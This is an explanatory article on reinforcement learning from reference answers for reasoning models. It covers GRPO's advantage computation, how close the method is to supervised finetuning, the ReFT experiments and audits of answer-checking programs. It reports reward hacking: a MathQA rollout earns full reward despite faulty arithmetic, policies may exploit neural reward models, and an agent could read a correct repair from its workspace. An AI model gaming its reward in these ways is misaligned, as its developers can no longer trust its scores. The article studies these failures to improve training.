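# Reinforcement learning from reference answers for reasoning models: how reliable the reward is and what it adds to supervised finetuning

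## How a reference answer becomes a reward

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Developers mostly use two kinds of training to produce one. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to predict worked solutions, called demonstrations, token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and training makes each one more or less probable depending on its reward.

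Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses training problems that each come with a reference answer. A verifier, which may be a short program or another language model, compares the model's final answer with the reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to read the solutions or train a model of human preferences to grade them. But the reward depends entirely on the reference answers (together, the answer key) and the comparison, and both can be wrong. RL's contribution is also uncertain, because the same answer key can be used to select good solutions for supervised finetuning.

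### One problem through the loop

In a problem where a batch of biscuits needs 3/4 of a cup of sugar, and the question is how much two thirds of a batch needs, the reference answer is 1/2.

The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to the question, say eight, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the policy draws each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities. Suppose two rollouts correctly multiply the fractions and the other six go wrong in various ways. A program extracts the final answer from each rollout, usually from a place specified in the instructions, such as a box, and the verifier compares it with the reference answer, 1/2.

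The rewards alone do not settle how to change the policy. A reward of 1 means little on a problem that the policy always solves and a good deal on one that it nearly always fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the usual algorithm in this field, therefore scores each rollout against the others in its group. The score is the rollout's advantage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, define it as follows:

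$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s + \delta}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With two correct rollouts out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. A correct rollout gets $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and a wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$.

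| Rollouts | What they do with 3/4 and 2/3 | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | multiply | 1/2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | divide | 9/8 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | subtract | 1/12 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | add | 17/12 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update then makes every token in the two correct rollouts somewhat more probable and every token in the other six somewhat less probable. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a pointless remark in a correct solution gets as much credit as the multiplication. The updated policy generates new rollouts, usually for other problems, and the process repeats.

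The rarer an outcome is within a group, the larger its advantage, whether positive or negative. If only one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65; if seven are correct, each gets +0.38 and the one failure gets −2.65. If all eight earn the same reward, every $r_i$ equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. This happens often, since a policy that solves a problem one time in a hundred will fail all eight rollouts 92 percent of the time. DAPO, an open RL recipe, discards such groups, as Gupta and Joshi note, while *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes removing in advance the problems that the model already solves consistently.

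Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward and compares the actual reward with that prediction. GRPO compares the reward with the group's average instead, so it doesn't need the second network. That network is typically as large as the policy, so dropping it saves roughly half the memory and compute of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

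### Clipping and the KL penalty

The complete GRPO objective has two further parts, both of which hold the policy back. For every token $t$ of every rollout $i$ the algorithm first works out a score:

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,A_i,\ \tilde\rho_{i,t}\,A_i\big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that wrote the rollout, and $\tilde\rho_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped, that is, held between a lower limit $1-\varepsilon_{\text{lo}}$ and an upper limit $1+\varepsilon_{\text{hi}}$. The algorithm averages these scores over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts of each group and over the questions. With $M(\theta)$ for the result, it maximises

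$$M(\theta)-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$ and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Clipping matters because training usually reuses each batch of rollouts for several updates, and the policy drifts away from the version that generated them. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) explains that a token's gradient becomes zero once its ratio has moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favours. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) sets the limits at 0.8 and 1.28, so a token in a rollout with a positive advantage gets no further gradient from that batch once its probability has risen by 28 percent.

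The last term penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_0$, normally a copy of the model from before RL began. The distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own rollouts, of the logarithm of the rollout's probability under the policy divided by its probability under $\pi_0$. Many recent recipes set $\beta$ to zero and rely on clipping alone, which leaves the policy freer to move far from its starting point, and this can help or hurt.

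### Supervised finetuning, and how near it is to reinforcement learning

Supervised finetuning has a shorter formula. Over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of questions $x$ with demonstrations $y$, it minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

that is, it makes each token of the demonstration more probable after the tokens before it. For this it needs the full text of a solution. RL needs only the question and the final answer, "1/2" in the biscuit problem, since the policy supplies the working itself. Answer keys are much cheaper to collect than written solutions, and this was a large part of the method's appeal.

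In practice the contrast is less sharp, because developers now use answer keys to help produce demonstrations. For one of the specialist models behind *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write solutions to 95,164 mathematics problems, and kept the 545,431 solutions that a judge model found to agree with the reference answer. A mistake in the answer key would therefore harm this kind of training too.

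The two methods are also closer in their mathematics than their formulas suggest. Strip RL down to its simplest version, with a reward of 0 or 1, no comparison with a group, no clipping and no penalty. For one question the aim is to maximise the probability of a correct answer, $p_\theta = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = p_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\ \big|\ r=1\big]$$

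Wrong rollouts have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing to the plain policy gradient. Each correct rollout contributes $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction in which SFT would move the model if that rollout were a demonstration. The plain policy gradient is therefore the SFT gradient on correct rollouts, provided that they are freshly sampled from the current policy. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) uses this relationship to train agents with two learners that share sampled turns and rewards and differ only in the weight they give each turn.

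The training objective determines how much weight each question gets. The factor $p_\theta$ in the formula gives little weight to hard questions, which have few correct rollouts. Filtering rollouts to keep just one correct solution per question removes that factor and in effect maximises $\log p_\theta$, which favours hard questions. GRPO lies in between, because it divides by the standard deviation. For a large group and without clipping, this turns the gradient into $\nabla p_\theta/\sqrt{p_\theta(1-p_\theta)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_\theta}$. Davis and Recht proved in 2025 that GRPO optimises an arcsine transformation of the expected reward, as *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports. Some recipes, such as the one in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, don't divide by the standard deviation. Without it,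 the advantages in the biscuit problem would be +0.75 and −0.25.

Besides this normalisation, practical RL adds negative examples. On the biscuit problem, GRPO uses all eight rollouts, whereas SFT would use only two. The negative examples come from subtracting a baseline, which has no effect on the gradient when averaged over everything the policy could write, because the probabilities sum to one and their gradients therefore sum to zero. The subtraction reduces the noise of an estimate from only eight samples, and pushing down particular wrong solutions over several updates may have effects that don't show up in this average, but it doesn't add new information about the right answer.

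The other thing RL adds to SFT is resampling. A fixed set of demonstrations becomes outdated as the model changes, whereas RL always trains the model on its current responses, including mistakes it has just started making. Rejection-sampling finetuning, which is SFT on sampled responses that a verifier has accepted, can approach this by sampling again from the updated model in each round. If the rounds are short enough, the remaining difference from the plain policy gradient disappears.

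### Where a wrong reward comes from

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers compare a final answer with a reference, execution-based checkers run a program against tests, and model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response. For reference answers, the practical choice is between a rule-based verifier, which is a program, and a judge, which is a language model. The mathematics verifier of *Olmo 3* is a typical rule-based verifier. It normalizes the notation, compares the two answers with the algebra library SymPy, and returns 1 or 0. Such rules are exact and take little compute, but they cover only the equivalences that a programmer thought of. A judge can handle paraphrase and answers in other languages, but its reward is less stable. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains an agent to search for information, combines the two by using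 a judge only when the rules are inconclusive.

Either kind of verifier can accept a wrong answer, which is a false positive, or reject a right one, which is a false negative. Youden's J, a common summary of how informative a verifier is, equals one minus the sum of the two error rates. What counts as an error depends on what the reward is for. Suppose the right answer is 1/2, and a rollout reaches it by subtracting 1/4 from 3/4 for no reason. Accepting the rollout is correct if the reward is only for right answers, but it is a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

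Their survey finds four places where errors enter the training loop. First, the answer key may be wrong or incomplete. For example, somebody may have divided instead of multiplying and stored 9/8 instead of 1/2. Second, the program may fail to extract the final answer. A rollout that ends "1/2 cup, or 8 tablespoons" is correct, but a program that takes the last number will extract 8. Third, the comparison may fail, since a verifier that matches strings treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Finally, the policy may have access to the verifier or its materials. This is hardly possible when the model only writes out a calculation, but it is a real concern when an agent can run commands. For training an agent to repair software, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes deleting all later versions of the code from the agent's workspace, because the agent could have read the correct repair in them, and blocking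 the commands that could retrieve them.

Because the advantage is relative, one wrong verdict changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. Suppose that one of the two correct biscuit rollouts gives its answer as 0.5 and the verifier, which matches strings, rejects it. Only one rollout in eight now earns a reward, and its advantage rises from +1.73 to +2.65. The rejected rollout's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, so training pushes the policy away from a correct solution. If the verifier instead accepts both correct answers but also accepts 17/12, three rollouts earn a reward and each gets +1.29. Training then reinforces the rollout that added the fractions as strongly as each one that multiplied them.

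### Measuring success, and what "the same data" means

The simplest measure of a trained model is how often a single response is correct, called pass@1. Researchers also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For one problem with success rate $p$, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a policy that solves the biscuit problem a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 0.90. Two models can have the same pass@1 over a set of problems but different pass@8. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has a pass@1 of 0.5 and a pass@8 of 0.996, while a model that always solves one and never the other scores 0.5 on both. A rise in pass@1 may therefore mean that the model has become reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, and pass@k at a large $k$ helps to distinguish this from an ability to solve new problems.

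Claims that RL beats SFT "on the same data", or the reverse, need similar care because the phrase has at least four meanings, and which method does better can depend on the meaning used.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first compared RL and SFT on the same mathematics questions. The RL run sampled eight rollouts per question, while the SFT run used one correct solution per question, or 15,607 in total when a larger model wrote them. Although the questions were the same, the RL model trained on about eight times as much text.

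One way to compare SFT with RL is to train two models on the same worked solutions, then continue SFT on one and switch the other to RL on the same problems. This isolates what the reward adds once the models have already learned from the solutions.

Matching SFT to RL can mean using the same number of rollouts, counting either only the correct ones or all of them. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct solutions as the RL run had produced, the training set grew to about 39,000 solutions. Matching all rollouts increased it to about 138,000, of which about 98,000 ended in a wrong answer. The SFT model had to imitate those too, because SFT has no way to mark a solution as bad.

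Or it can mean the same compute. Matching all rollouts in that experiment also equalised the compute used for gradients, but not the compute used to generate the solutions. Generation is a large part of RL's compute, and SFT avoids the need for it only if the demonstrations already exist.

### From self-training to the models of 2026

Training on checked answers predates the name RLVR. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which has a model write solutions, finetunes it on those that reach the reference answer, and repeats. As derived above, this is close to a policy gradient without the negative examples. Meanwhile, RL for language models was developing separately, using PPO to optimise a reward from a learned model of human preferences.

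In 2024, the DeepSeekMath project introduced GRPO, and the developers of Tülu 3, an open recipe for training language models after their initial pretraining, gave RLVR its name. DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous in January 2025. For the project's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers applied GRPO directly to a base model, with rule-based rewards for a correct answer and a correct format. They avoided a neural reward model because they had found that the model being trained may learn to exploit one during large-scale RL. For DeepSeek-R1 itself, they used SFT on thousands of long chains of thought before RL. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) retraces the project.

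SFT followed by RL is now the standard order, and the reward has hardly changed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes an RL stage with 349,300 prompts, of which 100,000 are mathematics problems with reference answers. The model submits its final answer through a dedicated tool, so extracting it involves much less guessing, and a program called Math-Verify compares it with the reference answer. RL for the smaller of the two models, with 8 billion parameters, used about a million rollouts, and the model's scores were still rising when the run ended.

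*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports scores before and after its main RLVR stage, which used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt. On TauBench Telecom, where the model handles customer service with tools, the score rose from 55.7 to 82.7. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, it fell from 85.1 to 84.5. The SFT stage had already included millions of mathematics solutions from other models, so the model may have had little left to learn from the reward, but comparing scores before and after RLVR cannot show what further SFT would have done instead.

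DeepSeek's final model now learns from the reward indirectly, through specialist models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trains separate specialists for different subjects, each with SFT followed by GRPO, and then merges them using on-policy distillation, without a final round of RL. In on-policy distillation, the merged model generates its own rollouts and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

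## ReFT: reinforcement learning on the questions used for supervised finetuning

Before RLVR had a name, Luong, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance (January 2024) directly compared RL with further SFT in *REFT*. They trained copies of the same model on the same questions. After a couple of passes through the data, they switched one copy from SFT to RL and kept some on SFT.

In an earlier attempt, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained an SFT model with a reward for right answers on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and cut its error rate from 22.3 to 20.2 percent. But their RL was repeated rejection-sampling finetuning, which doesn't use negative examples. Luong and colleagues used PPO, which does, and called the method ReFT, for reinforced fine-tuning. A 2025 survey, *Large Language Models Post-training*,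 listed reinforcement fine-tuning as a category separate from SFT.

### Two stages and three baselines

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the demonstrations, one per question, in two forms. One form explains the solution in words, and the other is a short Python program that outputs the answer. The training questions came from GSM8K (about 7,400), SVAMP (about 3,000 simpler arithmetic problems) and MathQA (about 15,000 multiple-choice questions). The main models, both from Meta, were CodeLLAMA-7B, built for programming, and Galactica-6.7B, built for science.

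ReFT begins with a warm-up, usually two epochs of SFT, an epoch being one pass through the training set. After that it uses only the questions and the reference answers. The policy writes a solution, a program extracts the answer, and the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer matches the reference} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is a number but the wrong one} \\ 0 & \text{if there is no answer to extract} \end{cases}$$

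The 0.1 reward applies only to datasets where every answer is a number, and is meant to give a weak policy something to learn from. Removing it lowered CodeLLAMA's score on GSM8K with programs only slightly, from 75.28 to 74.40. PPO also subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token. To predict the reward, Luong and colleagues added one linear layer to the policy instead of training a second network. A separate network did no better, scoring 75.15.

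The plain SFT baseline ran for 40 epochs, and the reported score comes from its best checkpoint. It uses the same questions, demonstrations and starting model as ReFT. But it repeats one solution per question, so ReFT could beat it merely by exposing the model to more solutions.

Offline self-training partly controls for that. Luong and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each question from the warm-up model, kept up to ten different correct ones, and then ran SFT for 20 epochs on these and the original demonstrations.

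Online self-training is the closest to ReFT. It starts from the same warm-up and samples continually from the current policy, but it updates the policy by SFT on the correct rollouts and the original demonstrations. It doesn't use wrong rollouts and has no KL penalty.

### The gains on GSM8K

These are the percentages of test questions answered correctly:

| Model | Training | GSM8K, words | GSM8K, programs | SVAMP, words | SVAMP, programs |
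|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLLAMA-7B | SFT | 43.59 | 63.68 | 58.09 | 75.40 |
| | Offline self-training | 45.10 | 68.00 | 60.20 | 77.69 |
| | Online self-training | 44.66 | 67.85 | 58.60 | 77.40 |
| | ReFT | 53.30 | 75.28 | 64.50 | 79.19 |
| Galactica-6.7B | SFT | 42.68 | 58.83 | 54.50 | 70.09 |
| | Offline self-training | 42.60 | 60.72 | 57.90 | 72.30 |
| | Online self-training | 47.84 | 62.93 | 59.40 | 74.59 |
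| | ReFT | 48.14 | 68.91 | 61.40 | 74.09 |

On GSM8K, ReFT raised CodeLLAMA's score over SFT by 9.7 points when the model reasoned in words and by 11.6 when it wrote programs. The test has 1,319 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, so these gains are far too large to be noise. Online self-training also gave the model more correct solutions to learn from but gained only 1.1 and 4.2 points, so the extra solutions explain only part of ReFT's gains. ReFT also worked on much smaller models. Codegen-350M, which has a twentieth of CodeLLAMA's parameters, went from 20.4 to 28.4 on GSM8K when writing programs.

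Luong and colleagues conclude that wrong rollouts are essential for guiding the policy's exploration. The results for Galactica support this less clearly. With reasoning written in words, it scored almost the same on GSM8K after online self-training (47.84) as after ReFT (48.14). With reasoning written as programs, it scored slightly higher on SVAMP after online self-training than after ReFT.

Part of the gain may come from RL teaching a model to give straight away the answer it already gave most often, but when CodeLLAMA was reasoning in words, RL also made the right answer the most common one on a net tenth of the questions. A majority vote over 100 responses raised the SFT model's score to 53.5, almost exactly what the ReFT model scored without voting. Voting raised the ReFT model's score to 63.2.

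Luong and colleagues didn't report pass@k, which would help show whether RL made new problems solvable. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports it for Llama-2 7B on GSM8K. Four epochs of SFT gave a pass@96 of 0.72, and PPO raised it to 0.77. However, stopping SFT after two epochs gave 0.76 without RL, because longer SFT makes the model's solutions less varied. PPO from that earlier checkpoint reached 0.80. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the RL-trained model found few solutions that a lightly finetuned model would not have found with enough samples.

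### Wrong rollouts or the KL penalty

When Luong and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, CodeLLAMA's accuracy on GSM8K with programs fell to 0. This complicates the comparison with online self-training, which also has no KL penalty. Online self-training might score lower because it ignores wrong rollouts, or because the model drifts too far from its starting point. Luong and colleagues mention overfitting and instability as risks of the method. They didn't run online self-training with a KL penalty, which would have separated the two explanations.

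A later experiment suggests that wrong rollouts mattered less than the ReFT researchers thought. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct rollouts alone and got an average of 52.3 on three mathematics benchmarks, against 52.5 for PPO. Adding PPO's clipping and its correction for slightly outdated rollouts raised the average to 56.1, against 56.3 for GRPO, which also trains on wrong rollouts. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, these last two methods scored 27.6 and 28.4. Wrong rollouts were still of some use, because training only on correct ones improved the models faster at first but quickly made their output less varied, and GRPO eventually overtook it.

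ReFT collapsed without the penalty despite clipping, which only limits how far the policy moves on one batch. Havrilla and colleagues' policy also collapsed without a penalty, after just over a hundred updates. They attribute this to the unusual text of GSM8K's solutions, which mix broken sentences with tagged calculations. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a penalty weight of only 0.0001 was enough to prevent a collapse.

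*DAPO* (2025) nevertheless drops the penalty, arguing that a policy learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point anyway. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps it and points out that arguments for dropping it often concern base models that have had no SFT. ReFT's policy had been through SFT, so its collapse is consistent with that distinction. However, *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a penalty strong enough to stabilise a long run also prevented further gains.

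### How much training each method got

ReFT's RL stage ran for 300 epochs, compared with 40 for SFT. At one rollout per question per epoch, that makes about 2.2 million rollouts on GSM8K, whereas the SFT model saw about 7,400 demonstrations 40 times each, or 0.3 million in total. ReFT's accuracy fell for roughly the first eight epochs because the layer that predicts the reward started from random values. Luong and colleagues list slow convergence as a limitation and warn that a higher learning rate makes collapse more likely.

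The SFT baseline might have done better with more solutions per question, but longer training would not have helped, since it was already overfitting as it approached 40 epochs. In Luong and colleagues' table of outside results, MathCoder, which was finetuned on about 80,000 extra examples, scores 67.8 on GSM8K in the column for solutions in words, where CodeLLAMA with ReFT scores 53.30. The models and data differ, so the comparison is not controlled, but it suggests that SFT on one GPT-3.5 solution per question is a weak baseline. Offline self-training is only a somewhat stronger one, with at most ten extra solutions per question, all from an early checkpoint.

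With more samples per question, finetuning on the model's own correct solutions can beat PPO. Havrilla and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per question, finetuned the original model on the distinct correct ones, and repeated this once with the improved model. Llama-2 7B scored 0.48 on GSM8K this way, compared with 0.44 for PPO and 0.41 for SFT alone. This comparison is also uneven, because their PPO runs peaked after about 60,000 rollouts, a tenth of what the repeated sampling used, and updated only a small set of added weights. Differences in tuning and budget may explain why PPO won in one study and lost in the other as much as the methods themselves do.

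ReFT shows that when a weak model has one demonstration per question, an answer key lets it keep learning after the demonstrations are used up, and that PPO made better use of the key than two simple kinds of self-training did. This is narrower than a general advantage of RL over SFT, and it may not carry over to strong models. CodeLLAMA answered fewer than half of a set of grade-school questions correctly after SFT, so it had much room to improve. By April 2025, Xiong and colleagues were starting from a 7-billion-parameter model that reached 81.3 percent on competition problems after GRPO. Later experiments also used far stronger demonstrations for SFT before adding RL.

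### A right letter from wrong working

ReFT had a different result on MathQA, where a rollout can earn the full reward despite faulty arithmetic. One question gives the diagonals of a rhombus as 18 cm and 22 cm and asks for the area, with the options A) 277, B) 266, C) 198, D) 288 and E) 212. The area is half the product of the diagonals, so 396/2 = 198, option C. One rollout that Luong and colleagues print uses the right formula but multiplies 18 by 22 to get 344, halves it to 172, which is not among the options, and then answers C. Because C matches the answer key, the rollout earns the full reward, and training makes every step in it more probable, including the faulty multiplication.

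The verifier graded the letter correctly, but a correct letter is weak evidence of a correct calculation, since a blind guess among five options is right a fifth of the time. Luong and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning the policy earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. To test this explanation, they also trained on a version of MathQA without options, where the model must give the numerical answer.

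| Model | Training | MathQA with options, words | Without options, words | With options, programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica-6.7B | SFT | 58.07 | 40.08 | 64.61 |
| | Offline self-training | 60.75 | 44.23 | 67.04 |
| | Online self-training | 59.38 | 43.78 | 61.24 |
| | ReFT | 58.13 | 45.23 | 70.47 |
| CodeLLAMA-7B | SFT | 56.01 | 37.32 | 64.79 |
| | Offline self-training | 59.81 | 41.24 | 68.53 |
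| | Online self-training | 56.95 | 38.06 | 68.85 |
| | ReFT | 60.13 | 42.24 | 71.83 |

Galactica's results fit the explanation well. When it reasoned in words, RL added nothing to SFT with answer options and 5.2 points without them. RL also helped when Galactica wrote programs, where a slip like 344 can't happen because the computer does the multiplication. CodeLLAMA's results fit poorly, because RL added almost as much with options (4.1 points) as without them (4.9). Removing the options also did not give ReFT a clear lead over offline self-training. The two methods scored within a point of each other for both models, which is less than the standard error of a single score.

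Lucky guesses also don't easily explain why offline self-training improved Galactica by 2.7 points where ReFT failed, since it selects solutions by the same letters and must have let in lucky guesses too. Perhaps guesses do more harm when they accumulate. Offline self-training filters the rollouts of one early checkpoint, whereas RL keeps sampling from a policy already changed by earlier lucky guesses. Luong and colleagues printed one example but did not count how many rewarded rollouts had faulty working, or check whether the share grew during training, so the policy may never have learned to exploit the answer options. They used a longer warm-up for MathQA in words to limit the damage, so the 58.13 already reflects that countermeasure.

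Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, split the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the right letter into two parts:

$$\Pr[\text{right letter} \mid \text{flawed reasoning}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options, $\lambda$ is the weight of pure guessing, and $s$ is the model's tendency to prefer the right option for some other reason, such as the wrong ones being implausible. Adding options shrinks only the second term. The rhombus example may well fall under the first term, since 198 is the option closest to 172.

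To see how much the wrong options matter, Guo and colleagues cut exam questions down to two options and trained models on them with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4 after training with the least tempting wrong option available and 53.2 with the most tempting. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9 and 47.0. So RL can make use of a question that guessing would get right half the time, if the wrong option is plausible enough that flawed reasoning leads to it. Guo and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 discarded multiple-choice questions or rewrote them without options, which avoids the problem.

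Numerical answers don't guarantee sound working either. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, where every answer is a whole number, human annotators found mistakes in 11.4 percent of the SFT model's solutions that reached the right answer, and in 12.1 percent after training with a reward for right answers. These estimates are rough, but they give no sign that the reward improved the reasoning behind right answers. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025), however, reports better reasoning and answers after RL on AQuA, another multiple-choice mathematics set, and a further improvement from giving less weight to questions the model cannot really solve.

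## How often answer-checking programs err

The MathQA verifier compared letters correctly, but with other kinds of answer, verifiers can get the comparison itself wrong. Widely used programs reject between 5 and 22 percent of the right answers to common math training problems, even though math should be the easiest subject to check, because answers are short and equality has an exact meaning. These programs seldom accept wrong answers. Judges can handle more kinds of answer but can accept many more wrong ones. Better verifiers have so far improved the trained model by a few points at most.

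### Extraction, normalisation and equivalence

A rule-based verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer, removes spaces, units and formatting commands, and then tests whether the result equals the reference. The simplest programs compare strings, and better ones turn both answers into algebraic expressions and check whether their difference simplifies to zero.

How a program extracts the final answer from a response can alone shift a model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Extraction can also cause a program to accept wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) tested Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, on 100 constructed responses to arithmetic problems. The library accepted all 40 right responses and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. Those ten contained the reference value somewhere in the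 prose but never marked it as the final answer, and whether accepting them is a bug depends on what the designer wanted the program to check.

Normalisation and equivalence checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers. A program that compares strings rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2, as in the biscuit problem, and also rejects "1/2." if it doesn't strip the full stop. Algebra software prevents only some of these errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a rule-based verifier rejecting 45° when the reference is π/4, and rejecting n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference is the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n.

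Problems with more than one valid answer are even harder to check. If a problem asks for a fraction between 1/3 and 1/2 and the reference is 2/5, then 3/7 is also right. The two fractions aren't equal, so a program that compares only the two answers has to reject 3/7.

### An audit with rewritten reference answers

To find out which forms of correct answer the programs reject, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a space or a full stop. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a false negative, and nobody has to grade it. About 3,000 of the answers came from existing datasets. Xin created the other 2,000 because sets and intervals are rare in those datasets.

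The audit covered four configurations. Two used Math-Verify, one set to read LaTeX (the notation in which models usually write formulas) and the other set to read plain expressions. The third was a string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project, and the fourth was a cascade that tries string matching, then a numerical comparison, then algebra.

| Configuration | Rewrites counted | Accepted (%) | Accepted, dataset answers only (%) |
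|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2 | 87.8 |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9 | 84.1 |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8 | 57.5 |

Xin scores each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the range from 53.8 to 95.2 percent is not quite a spread on identical inputs, although Xin describes it that way. The string normaliser's score leaves out 2,696 sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. If all 31,266 rewrites count for every configuration, the string normaliser accepts 87 percent and the plain-expression version of Math-Verify about 42 percent. The spread is still over 40 points, but the string normaliser no longer scores highest. The cascade fails differently, returning no verdict on 12.7 percent of rewrites but never rejecting one it could read.

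Whitespace and punctuation account for 93.0 percent of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1 percent of those of its plain-expression configuration. For example, both accept one half written as a LaTeX fraction but reject it when a full stop follows. Stripping a full stop is much easier than parsing difficult notation. The percentages also depend on the test set, in which half of all rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. The LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2 percent of those rewrites and 37.5 percent of rewritten sets, but the test included far fewer sets. A model that boxes its answer will also usually put the full stop outside the box. The string normaliser rejected a quarter of the rewrites that involved fractions and decimals, such as "0.5" for "1/2".

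The audit also turned up a false positive. Numerical comparisons need some tolerance, so that 0.33333 can match 1/3, and the cascade accepts a response $a$ for a reference $b$ whenever

$$|a-b| \le 10^{-4}\,|b|$$

The cascade permits an error of 0.01 percent of the reference, so it accepts some wrong integers when the reference is large. For a reference of 12,000 the permitted error is 1.2, so 12,001 passes. For 1,200 it is 0.12, so 1,201 fails. For 1,200,000, anything within 120 passes. Xin tried 1,287 answers that were off by one, and the cascade accepted every one whose reference was at least 10,000 and rejected the rest. The other three configurations accepted none. Tests with references below 10,000 would miss this bug, and comparing integers exactly would remove it.

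### False negatives in models' own responses

Rewrites can reveal the kinds of errors a program makes, but measuring how often it makes them requires real responses. Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics datasets used for RL and had GPT-4o decide which were right. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. The table gives each program's recall, the percentage of right answers it accepted, on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model at the time. The last column comes from WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes physics and finance.

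| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (string matching) | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

In every case, at least 98 percent of the answers these programs accepted were right. False negatives, where a program rejects a right answer, are more of a concern, partly because they became more common as the model answering the questions got stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to compare.

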